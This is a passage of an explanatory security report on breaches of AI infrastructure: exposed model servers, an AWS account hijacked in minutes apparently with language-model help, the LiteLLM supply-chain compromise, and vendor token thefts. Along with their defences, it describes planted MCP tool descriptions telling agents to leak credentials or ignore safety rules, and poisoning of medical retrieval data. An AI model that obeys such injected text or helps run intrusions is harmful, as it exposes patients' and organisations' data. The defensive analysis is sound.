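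The use of ARTEX began earlier and continued afterwards. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals were using it by August and lists healthcare and energy among the sectors attacked. The alert's notable cases involve stolen personal data and access to customers of a backup service, with no mention of altered AI output. The developer took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October, but copies kept spreading, and many ARTEX users evidently left their own servers open too. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed to the internet, most of which first appeared after the removal.

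The ARTEX attackers used stolen access for their own operations, but attackers can also sell access to open servers through the resale trade described earlier. Evidence includes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign that the security company Pillar Security observed through decoys. The company recorded about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 and linked them to a marketplace that resold access to models. That figure counts visits to decoys rather than sales, so the size of the business remains unknown.

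### If a hospital ward uses the open server

The most likely effect on a hospital is slow or missing answers, because strangers can cause them just by using the server, even if they mean no harm. Elzer and colleagues timed Ollama's responses to make their decoy servers convincing, and allowed 52 to 54 seconds for switching to a model that was not already in memory. Suppose a ward's server has room for one model, and a stranger requests a model other than the ward's every two minutes. If a doctor asks a question between each of those requests, the server has to switch models twice every two minutes, which takes about 106 of the 120 seconds. Researchers have observed such requests from strangers, as well as deliberate attempts to overload a server, but the effect on a ward is inferred.

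Strangers might also read what doctors type. Visitors to the Ollama decoys asked the model to reveal earlier messages 138 times. Such a request would expose another person's words only if the application had put both people's messages in the same conversation. A gateway's logs are a more likely source of leaks, since they can contain every question and answer. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a gateway is a "control point" because it handles identity, prompts, logs and access to models.

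In October 2026, LiteLLM's developers found an intruder in one of their own internet-facing installations. At first they believed the intruder had copied employees' GitHub tokens from its logs, because they had seen a coding agent include such tokens in its answers (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026). After further analysis, they blamed a master key that they had accidentally published in May and failed to revoke, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. The case shows that logs can contain secrets nobody meant to put there, though it doesn't prove that anyone stole tokens from them. A hospital's logs could contain patients' drug lists.

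Strangers could also replace the model or change its settings. Suppose the ward application requests a model from the server by name. A stranger who can create models could give that name to a version with different instructions, and the application would send it the next question without reporting an error. The 29 attempts to reuse official names show that people try this, either to deceive users or to test what the server allows. Amazon saw a related attempt in August 2026, when someone tried to add false tool descriptions to a decoy MCP server, with instructions for agents to send their credentials elsewhere or ignore their safety rules. The descriptions never took effect, and Amazon saw no agent use them. None of these decoy studies recorded a changed answer that reached a real user.

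A hospital can prevent much of this by keeping the server off the public internet or by requiring a login for every part of it. Digital Matters also recommends changing all default passwords. If strangers could ever have reached a weakly protected gateway, the hospital should replace the providers' keys as it would after a theft and check that the models and instructions on the server are still the ones it installed.

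## A cloud account taken over in under ten minutes

A cloud account holds documents, programs, keys and logs, along with the rules for who may use them. On 28 November 2025 an attacker found one set of keys to a company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and gained administrator rights over it about eight minutes later. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstructed the attack for Sysdig from AWS's record of actions in the account. They do not name the company.

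### From a test key to an administrator

The keys were in public storage buckets, the online folders where AWS customers keep files, next to retrieval data for the victim's AI models. The attacker was searching for bucket names typical of AI tools, which these had. The victim had created the keys for testing, but they still worked. They belonged to an AWS "user", an identity that can represent a program or a person. The victim had probably set this one up to run routine model tasks.

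The user could view settings and resources across most of the account. It had limited access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running hosted models, and could change cloud functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. It could not create administrators or issue keys for them.

A cloud function runs with its own role, which can have wider permissions than the user who edits the function. One function in this account had an administrator's role. The attacker replaced its code and ran it to create a new key for an existing administrator.

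This took three attempts. The first version of the code targeted a user called adminGH, which lacked administrator rights despite its name, but a later version succeeded with a user called frick. Eleven minutes after taking the original keys, the attacker had used frick to create another administrator, backdoor-admin. Gaining rights in this way is called privilege escalation, and Brucato and Clark describe this route as known and documented. The victim could have closed it by denying the original user the right to edit that function or by giving the function a role with fewer permissions.

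### Two hours inside

The attacker used six roles and five users, 11 identities in all. Brucato and Clark count 19 because they count each of the 14 sessions in which the attacker used a role as a separate identity. An intruder with 11 identities is hard to remove, because cancelling one leaves the others working. The attacker also changed internet address with each request, so a search for one suspicious address would have found little.

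The account was one of several in the victim's organisation, and the attacker tried to get into others. All the attempts that Brucato and Clark list failed. Inside the account, the attacker collected stored secrets, logs, program code and internal files.

LLMjacking began after nearly an hour. The attacker first confirmed that the account was not recording prompts and answers, then called models 13 times in 53 minutes. The attacker next tried to rent computing power, but AWS had no capacity for the machine they wanted. They started a smaller one at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes, for reasons that remain unclear. Those five minutes cost about $2.73. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* mentions a cost of $23,600, which is the price of running the machine for a full month.

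The attack lasted an hour and 51 minutes, until the attacker lost access. By then the attacker had also stored a script for a program that would have given new model credentials to anyone who visited a web address, but had not used it.

### Did a language model do the work?

Brucato and Clark believe that the attacker used language models throughout, to explore the account, write code and make decisions. They cite the speed of the attack and the style of the code, which had comments in Serbian and unusually thorough error handling. One session was called "claude-session", and the attacker tried to enter accounts with implausible numbers, such as 123456789012. A script also tried to download training software from a nonexistent GitHub page under Anthropic's name.

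Each of these clues has another possible explanation. The escalation route was documented, so the attacker could have brought a finished script and changed only the target's name between attempts. Digits in counting order are a common placeholder, which a careless person might forget to replace. Anyone can choose a session name. The non-existent page is harder to explain, because people who write a download command usually know the address. But the script would have carried on if the download failed, so the address may also have been a placeholder.

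Together, the clues make it likely that a model wrote some of the code. They are weaker evidence that a model chose the steps during the attack, because a person running scripts a model wrote earlier would leave many of the same traces. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* overstates the evidence when it reports that the clues "confirmed" the use of AI, since Brucato and Clark present them only as strong indications.

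How much the attacker relied on AI makes little difference to what the victim should have fixed. Shane Barney, head of information security at Keeper Security, told Hackread that AI "removes hesitation" but that this was not a new kind of attack. He blamed loose limits on identities and privileges. Speed does matter for the response, because an alert read after an hour comes too late to prevent a takeover that takes eight minutes.

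### What AWS answers for and what the customer does

AWS told Hackread that its services "operated as designed" and that the attacker got in through misconfigured storage buckets. It did not dispute the sequence of events.

This reply follows AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, and those duties vary by service. On a rented machine, the customer has to update the operating system and configure the firewall. For a storage bucket, AWS manages the operating system, while the customer decides who can read the files and whether to use particular kinds of encryption.

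By that division, the customer was responsible for every weakness in this case: the public buckets, the working keys inside them, the user's right to edit the function, the function's administrator role and the missing model logs. AWS's reply is fair but incomplete, because a service can operate as designed and still be easy to misconfigure. Tenable, which sells cloud-security products, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* that 14% of organisations using Bedrock had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one bucket of AI training data. Those buckets were not necessarily open, and only 5% of the organisations had a bucket with overly broad permissions.

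Providers can also limit the damage from a customer's mistake. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes how criminals misused the accounts that copy user identities between a company's own network and Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft has since restricted what those accounts can do.

If a hospital's ward assistant runs in the software vendor's cloud account, the vendor is the cloud customer and sets the permissions. The hospital may have no way to see that a storage bucket is public, so it has to settle in the contract who checks for public buckets.

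### The same rights over a ward assistant

Brucato and Clark report no altered documents, swapped models or deleted services, and no harm to people who relied on the victim's systems. The attacker changed the function's code to gain more rights, and model logging was already off. The attacker also looked for AI agents and Bedrock's managed retrieval stores, but the account used neither. An intruder with the same rights in the account behind a hospital's ward assistant could do considerably more damage.

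An administrator could edit the drug guidelines, and a small edit can be hard to spot. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an experimental study, includes a genuine chest X-ray report that found no acute problem and a falsified version of it. The false version is worded like an ordinary report and describes a slightly enlarged heart and faint shadows at the base of the lungs.

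Narrow roles are the main way to prevent this. The assistant only needs to read the guidelines, so the hospital can give write access only to the process that publishes approved updates. Versioned storage keeps the old copy whenever somebody changes a document, so staff can see the edit and undo it. But somebody has to compare the versions, and an administrator may be able to delete the old ones.

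Checking the original documents may not be enough either, because a retrieval system usually searches an index, a processed copy that makes passages quick to find. Researchers at the security company XM Cyber, writing in The Hacker News (2026), found that an intruder with certain permissions in Bedrock could obtain the keys to some of these indexes and gain full control of them. The assistant could then quote altered text even though the originals were still correct. The hospital can guard against this by regularly rebuilding the index from documents it has checked.

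**Swapping the model.** If the hospital keeps its own copy of the model, an intruder could replace the file or alter the numbers inside it that determine its answers. Smith and Ingram recommend protecting model files with checksums or digital signatures. A checksum is a short value that a program computes from the whole file. If $H$ is the method of computing it, $f$ the approved file and $f'$ the file now in storage, the hospital loads $f'$ only if

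$$H(f') = H(f)$$

With a good method, nobody can in practice make a different file with the same checksum. But an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the stored checksum, $H(f)$. A digital signature is stronger because making a valid one requires a secret key, which the publisher can keep outside the hospital's cloud account. The program that loads the model must refuse files without a valid signature, and the intruder must be unable to change that program. The hospital also needs to record which version it approved, since an old, faulty version may still have a valid signature.

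The same checks help when a model comes from a public repository. Hugging Face, one such repository, suffered a breach in July 2026, though its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

When the provider hosts the model, the hospital has no model file to check, and an intruder could switch models by changing a setting. AWS lets an organisation set a rule above its individual accounts that permits only listed models, whatever rights the caller has. Brucato and Clark recommend such a rule as a defence against LLMjacking. It would also stop an intruder from switching to an unlisted model, but not from switching between listed ones.

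An intruder could alter the code that passes the model's answers to the doctor. If the model correctly warned that two drugs clash, the altered code could remove the warning before the doctor saw it. The intruder might not even need administrator access. In Sysdig's case, the stolen user account could already edit at least one function when the attacker arrived. If a ward assistant depended on such a function, the first stolen key would be enough to alter it.

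Brucato and Clark advise customers to give permission to change a function's code only to the identities that install software, and only for particular functions. They also recommend keeping an unchangeable copy of every version and directing the application to one named version. An intruder would then have to upload new code and separately redirect the application to it, which requires more permissions and leaves more traces.

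The assistant's standing instructions and safety filters need the same protection as its code. XM Cyber found that an intruder with the right permission could rewrite stored instructions while the application kept running. Monitoring that looks for newly installed software could easily miss such a change.

An intruder with administrator access could stop the recording of questions and answers, delete past records or send new ones to storage that the intruder controls. The assistant would keep working, but the hospital might be unable to find out which doctors had received false advice. In Sysdig's case, AWS's record of actions showed that the attacker had called models, but model logging was off, and the record of actions did not contain the text of the prompts or answers.

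A copy of the logs in a separate cloud account would survive an attack on the first account, provided that no role in the first account allows changes in the second. That condition matters because the attacker in Sysdig's case tried to cross between accounts. The hospital should also set an alarm for when logs stop arriving and strictly limit who can read the second account.

**Deleting the service.** Microsoft documented a real attack of this kind, though not on an AI system. The criminal group Storm-0501 broke into a large company with several subsidiaries and gained the highest rights in one of its cloud environments. It did this through an administrator account that belonged to no particular person and had no second login check. The group copied the company's data, deleted large amounts of it along with backups, and demanded a ransom.

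Some deletions failed at first because the company had locked certain resources and made some stored files unchangeable for a set time. The group used its administrator rights to remove many of these protections and continued deleting. It could not delete the files that were still protected, so it encrypted them with a new key and then deleted the key. The loss of those files may not have been permanent, because Microsoft's cloud keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default.

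A hospital therefore needs at least one backup that the administrators of its main account cannot delete. The backup should include the assistant's settings, instructions and code as well as its documents, or staff will have to rebuild those from memory. Restoring everything could still take hours or days, and the ward would depend on its safe fallback until then.

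## The compromised LiteLLM library, March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages. The added code searched any machine it ran on for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. Installing an ordinary update was enough to expose these victims, whereas the victim in Sysdig's case had left its keys where strangers could find them.

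LiteLLM, the gateway software described earlier, translates requests for more than 100 language models into a single format, which lets a developer change models without rewriting the application (TechRadar, *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, 2026). It also comes as a library, code that programmers build into their own Python programs. Both forms need keys for the model providers, and they often run beside other programs that have their own keys. For example, a hospital application's server may hold the password to a patient database. A build machine, which turns source code into finished software, may hold the credentials for publishing that software and installing it on working systems.

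### From a security scanner to a publishing key

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish software when somebody changes the code. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an automated attacker called hackerbot-claw stole a powerful access token in late February through a badly configured step in Trivy's own pipeline. Outsiders could trigger that step by proposing a code change.

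Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) explains that at least one compromised identity still worked while Aqua was issuing new secrets, and that an intruder could collect those secrets as they were issued if the identity could read them.

On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the surviving access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on the ready-made step that other GitHub projects use to run the scanner. A pipeline that used one of those labels received malicious code, which searched the build machine for secrets and then ran the real scan. Because the job could finish normally, its owner had little reason to investigate.

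LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version. According to CloudSEK's timeline, the pipeline's steps shared one set of environment variables, which included the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI and on two other services. The malicious version of Trivy could read these credentials, although a scanner doesn't need them. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, somebody uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later.

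The link between the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises is well supported but not completely documented. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the maintainers believe the compromise originated with Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) more firmly attributes the uploads to a token exposed through Trivy. PyPI can see how an upload arrived, but not necessarily how the uploader got the token. Nobody has published the record of the build job that leaked it.

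Trend Micro concludes that TeamPCP's campaign reached LiteLLM through tools that developers share and did not specifically target AI infrastructure, though the keys in a gateway made LiteLLM valuable to the attackers.

### How unused code could run

A Python program normally runs a library's code only after it imports, or loads, the library. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in one of the gateway's files and did nothing until a program loaded that file.

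Version 1.82.8 had the same code and an extra file, litellm_init.pth. Python reads files ending in .pth whenever it starts, before it runs the user's program. These files mainly tell Python where to look for packages, but they can also contain code that Python runs. A billing script unrelated to AI could therefore set off the theft if it used the same Python installation.

Some people had LiteLLM without knowing it, because other AI tools, including MLflow and CrewAI, use it as a component and can install it automatically. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, wrote in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that version 1.82.8 had reached it through an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor.

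FutureSearch found the compromise because of a bug in the attackers' code. The .pth file started another copy of Python, which read the same file and started another copy, and so on. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the machine ran out of memory and its user traced the problem to LiteLLM. Without the bug, the theft could have continued for much longer.

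The malware looked for:

- environment variables, including those that hold keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models
- credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds
- SSH keys and database passwords
- tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines.

The malware encrypted the data it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM did not own. If that failed, it created a public project in the victim's GitHub account and put the stolen data there. It also installed a backdoor named "System Telemetry Service", which checked for further programs to run. Deleting LiteLLM did not remove this backdoor. According to CloudSEK's timeline, public reports do not establish that all of these functions worked on every affected machine.

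### The date, the minutes and the downloads

LiteLLM's statement dates the uploads to 24 March. Coopersmith (2026) warned a security mailing list about both versions that same day, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. Some accounts date the attack to 27 March, but that is when LiteLLM last updated the main text of its statement.

Sources disagree on how long the packages were available before PyPI quarantined them to stop further downloads. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes. An alert on the NHS Digital website gives the quarantine time as 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. PyPI's figure is the best because PyPI carried out the quarantine and kept a record of the steps before it. The first report of malware arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is already longer than the 40 minutes LiteLLM reports.

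SOCRadar puts the quarantine at about 11:19 UTC, exactly 40 minutes after the upload, so it probably calculated that time from LiteLLM's figure. An organisation that searched only those 40 minutes of its records would have covered about a quarter of the real window. LiteLLM's advice to check every installation made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC is safer. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that the maintainers and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00.

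PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. Over 152 minutes, that is

$$\frac{119{,}000}{152} \approx 783 \text{ downloads a minute.}$$

LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so roughly 46% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest. PyPI's own estimate is 40–50%. SOCRadar's claim of "hundreds of thousands of automated installs" is too high even on its own assumptions, since 3.4 million downloads a day comes to about 94,000 in 40 minutes. The PyPI figure is also not a count of victims, because one pipeline may download a package many times in an afternoon and security researchers download malware to study it.

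VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that researchers at the security firms Endor Labs and JFrog traced the malicious code to the packages on PyPI, not to the source code on GitHub. LiteLLM also found no malicious code in its main source and concluded that the attacker had bypassed its normal publishing process. These findings are evidence against a rival account, in which the attackers submitted poisoned code to LiteLLM's public project and the developers accepted it as an ordinary contribution. That account may have grown out of the earlier theft at Trivy, where a proposed code change did play a part.

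### What CloudSEK counted

In August 2026, CloudSEK (2026) announced that it had identified more than 2,500 organisations potentially affected by the LiteLLM incident and about 434,000 software pipelines linked to it. The number of pipelines is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads. According to an August report in The Hacker News, the figure refers to files that the attackers captured and CloudSEK later obtained. Qualysec's *Trivy Breach Cascades Into LiteLLM, Potentially Exposing Thousands of Organizations* (2026) also warns against treating each file as a separate pipeline.

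CloudSEK obtained the files from confidential intelligence sources and matched the files to organisations using clues such as company web domains, code repositories and the names of build machines. A "high-confidence" match means there is strong evidence that a file came from a particular organisation, not that the file contained credentials or that anybody used them. Volkswagen's row, for example, has 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets. Another row has 3,459 secrets from only six files, perhaps because one program printed all its settings into a log.

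SOCRadar analysed the records of 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 of them (95%) first appeared in the data before 24 March, and so before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy build came out. The well-known count therefore mostly measures the Trivy compromise. Only 103 organisations first appeared on 24 March, although some of the others may have lost more secrets that day through LiteLLM.

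The kinds of secrets exposed also suggest that most of the organisations in the count lost them through an ordinary security tool. Records for 321 organisations contained Amazon cloud keys, and 481 contained private keys of the sort used to log in to servers or prove identity. OpenAI keys appeared for 157, about 7% of the total. *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (Willing, 2026) repeats CloudSEK's description of the incident as the year's largest attack of its kind on AI infrastructure. That description fits the compromise of LiteLLM itself, but probably not the way most of these organisations lost their secrets.

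CybelAngel's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that in August the company's analysts obtained data stolen in the attack, picked out the records relevant to its clients and told each organisation concerned about the exposure. This supports CloudSEK's claim that such files exist, but it is not an independent count of victims.

### From leaked secrets to trains and aircraft

The organisations named include several whose work can endanger people. TechRadar lists the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, the defence and aerospace group Thales, and Airbus U.S. Space & Defense. In SOCRadar's table, Deutsche Bahn has 25 secrets from 35 pipeline runs and Thales has 146 from 266. The delivery company FedEx, which runs its own fleet of aircraft, has 164 secrets from 147 runs.

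The TechRadar, CloudSEK and SOCRadar accounts include no reply from these companies and no evidence that anyone reached the systems that run trains, aircraft or weapons. The data cannot rule this out, because the last record dates from 24 March and a thief could have used a credential at any time afterwards.

Whether a stolen secret could affect a train depends on what the pipeline it came from was building. A token for testing a company's careers page is of little use against a signalling system, but a credential that can publish software for onboard equipment is much more dangerous, because the company's own update process could deliver the attacker's code. CloudSEK's totals do not separate these cases. Even with a publishing credential, an attacker would still have to get past any checks between the build machine and the train.

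In other cases, there is evidence that the thieves used what they took. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that attackers had entered a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy stage. They took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that the LiteLLM stage exposed sensitive customer data from Mercor, an AI recruiting company. The security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. This use is the most worrying for a hospital or a railway, because ransomware can stop a service as well as expose data.

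Suppose the vendor of the hospital's ward assistant had rebuilt its gateway on the afternoon of 24 March, before the quarantine, and fetched the newest LiteLLM. The malware could have stolen the key for the model and any credentials on that machine for the retrieval store and patient records. The runaway copies of Python might also have crashed the gateway and left doctors without the assistant. The known code was not written to alter a model's answers, but the backdoor could download other programs, and a program running on the gateway could change the text passing through it.

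### Defences and their limits

A lock file lists the exact version and checksum of every package an application uses, so the installer rejects anything else. PyPI warns that listing version numbers without checksums is not enough. The March compromise did not affect LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, because its developers had specified exact versions of its components.

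A version label alone gives weaker protection because its owner, or a thief with the owner's credentials, may be able to move it to different code, as happened to Trivy's labels on GitHub. PyPI therefore recommends identifying such code by its commit hash, a value computed from the content.

Staying on one version of a library can also become unsafe as new flaws are found in it. After the attack, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, which was free of the malware, until it had a verified new release. But LiteLLM later disclosed a flaw in how the gateway checks API keys, which affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A hospital that had stayed on 1.82.6 to avoid the malware would have been exposed to attacks through this flaw.

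A middle course is to wait a few days before installing a new release. A three-day delay would have kept out both malicious versions, because PyPI removed them within hours. The same delay would hold back urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends pairing it with a tool that finds such fixes and lets them through. Delaying a fix can be dangerous because attackers study published fixes to learn how to exploit the flaw. LiteLLM now plans to give organisations the most serious fixes privately before it publishes them.

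The stolen PyPI token was long-lived and worked outside LiteLLM's normal publishing process. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, accepts releases from a particular build pipeline and gives that pipeline a short-lived token. Trusted Publishers can also attach a signed record of where a release came from. After the attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers and began signing its container images.

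These measures did not prevent a second compromise. On 21 October 2026, after an intruder had used the unrevoked master key described earlier, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, and this time the container images were affected too. A signature can show which pipeline produced a package, but not whether the owner controlled that pipeline. In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, so there is no longer one to steal. That change alone would not stop a compromised pipeline from signing malware. PyPI also recommends that a person approve each release, which helps only if that person's account is secure and they check what the pipeline built.

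Running the Trivy scanner in an environment without publishing credentials would have limited the damage in March, because the malicious version would have found no PyPI token there. LiteLLM has since rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments. The step that publishes the software still needs permission to publish, and any malicious tool inside that step can misuse it, so the step should contain as few outside programs as possible.

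**Component inventories** help an organisation find out whether its software contains a compromised package. An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the packages in a product and their versions, including packages included within other packages. A hospital could use its vendor's inventory to discover that the ward assistant contains LiteLLM, even if nobody there has heard of the library.

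But an inventory of the finished assistant would probably not mention Trivy, because a scanner examines the product without becoming part of it. The hospital also needs to know which tools its vendor's pipeline runs and which secrets they can read. Willing says a company should be able to list its pipelines and credentials, among other things. An inventory made in April might also show a clean version of LiteLLM even though a malicious one had run in March, on a build machine that may have existed for only a few minutes. SOCRadar advises checking the lock files and job logs from the day of the compromise.

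**Replacing every exposed secret** is the only one of these measures that deals with credentials the attackers already have. LiteLLM told affected users to treat all credentials on the machine as compromised, not only their model keys. As after the React2Keys campaign, users have to remove the backdoor first, preferably by rebuilding the machine. They also have to cancel all the old credentials at the same time, which Aqua failed to do.

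The stolen credentials remained valuable long after PyPI removed the packages. SOCRadar found a seller on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of data from the campaign. In August, nearly five months after the attack, the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked. TechRadar reports that the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. TechRadar does not say how many keys Beaumont tried, so his test cannot show how common the problem was. Staff may have created new keys without cancelling the old ones. An organisation can check for this by trying each old key and confirming that the service refuses it.

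## Vendors that passed on access: Drift, Mercor and Claude Mythos

The LiteLLM attackers reached their victims through software that the victims installed. A supplier that holds access to its customers' systems can also expose those customers without sending them anything. Drift, a chat agent, held working tokens for hundreds of companies' accounts. In the reported misuse of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from Anthropic, people got in using a contractor's login and leaked information about how Anthropic names its models.

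### The tokens that Drift held

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk with visitors. It also connects to other services those companies use, especially Salesforce, where many keep their customer records. Drift stored an OAuth token or an API key for each connection.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* updates page reports Mandiant's finding that an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody yet knew how the attacker had entered the GitHub account.

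Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reproduces some of the queries. The attacker counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported the details, with up to 10,000 cases in a single query. Afterwards they searched the copies for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. People asking for technical help sometimes paste passwords into their messages, so support cases are a good place to find them. With credentials found this way, the attacker could get into systems that had no connection with Drift.

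The attack did not require a flaw in Salesforce. Password and phone-code checks did not stop it, because the customer had already passed them when it connected Drift.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them. Neither figure measures how many lost a working password or key.

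### Cutting the connection

On 20 August, two days after the last theft from Salesforce that Google recorded, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. An access token opens a service for a limited time, and a refresh token obtains a new one when it expires, so a thief with a valid refresh token could have kept getting in. The revocation closed the connection, but customers still had to find and replace every secret in the copied data.

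Salesloft at first wrongly told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On 28 August, Google's researchers confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for the Drift Email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google accounts. They advised every Drift customer to treat all the tokens and keys it had given Drift as compromised. A company that trusted the first announcement would have left some of those tokens and keys in place for about another week. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no notice that it was affected but checked anyway and found one exposed email account.

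Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but it had to ask each customer to cancel the API keys they had created for Drift in other services. It took Drift offline on 5 September, and the chat agent disappeared from customers' websites until 16 September. Salesforce had also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, although Mandiant found evidence of only limited reconnaissance there. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Salesforce later reconnected the main product but kept Drift disabled.

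Salesloft's AI agents kept working while its main product was disconnected, as the company had assured customers they would, but the agent that summarises sales deals had only the records from the last update before the disconnection. That is a nuisance for a sales team, but a hospital's ward assistant in the same position would go on checking prescriptions against a drug list that lacked the morning's changes, and its answers would look as reliable as ever. After a supplier loses its connection, the assistant should show doctors how old its data is or refuse to answer.

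### "Allow All": Vercel and Context.ai

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, suffered a similar breach in April 2026 through Context.ai, a company it had never hired. In June 2025, Context.ai had released an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant this broad access to its Google Workspace, which holds Vercel's email and documents.

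An attacker who had broken into Context.ai's AWS environment apparently used one of its stored tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. The attacker decrypted environment variables belonging to a limited group of customers. Those customers had not marked the variables as "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a variable's value later.

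The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name ShinyHunters, a known extortion group, offered the stolen data for $2 million. Vercel and several partners, including GitHub and Microsoft, found no tampering with the software packages Vercel publishes, so the breach did not spread the way the Trivy compromise had.

Context.ai had noticed the intrusion in March. It hired investigators, told one customer and shut down the office suite. It realised only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the attacker had probably taken tokens too. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February. Context.ai does not mention the malware in its statement.

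Shutting down a product does not cancel the tokens it has stored. Google issued these tokens and would normally accept them until they expired or somebody revoked them. If Context.ai had revoked every token in March, any that the attacker had not yet used would have been useless.

### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson confirmed a security breach and described Mercor as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM compromise (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2 April 2026).

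Mercor gave details almost three months later, in a letter of 25 June to the experts it works with. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) explains that the malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data including personal information. PyPI had removed the malicious packages within three hours, so the intruder probably used stolen credentials or the backdoor for most of that week. The letter calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", a description that fits Trivy better.

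Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed much more. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) puts the claimed total at about 4 TB, including 939 GB of source code, whereas The Record reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. The gang also published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but not how much. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims.

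It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. A different group, TeamPCP, attacked LiteLLM, and researchers at the security firm Wiz believed the two groups had recently begun working together. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, however, reports that Lapsus$ used the LiteLLM compromise to target Mercor deliberately.

Mercor's customers most need to know whether the files revealed anything about their models. Nolan treats reports of exposed datasets and secret AI projects as unconfirmed. Mercor's June letter mentions neither, but it was written to individuals about their own data, so the omission is weak evidence that the customers were safe. The OECD's description of exposed customer data, cited earlier, goes beyond what Mercor confirmed in April or in that letter. Meta evidently took the risk seriously, since it paused its contracts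 with Mercor, according to Tom's Hardware.

### A restricted model and a guessed location

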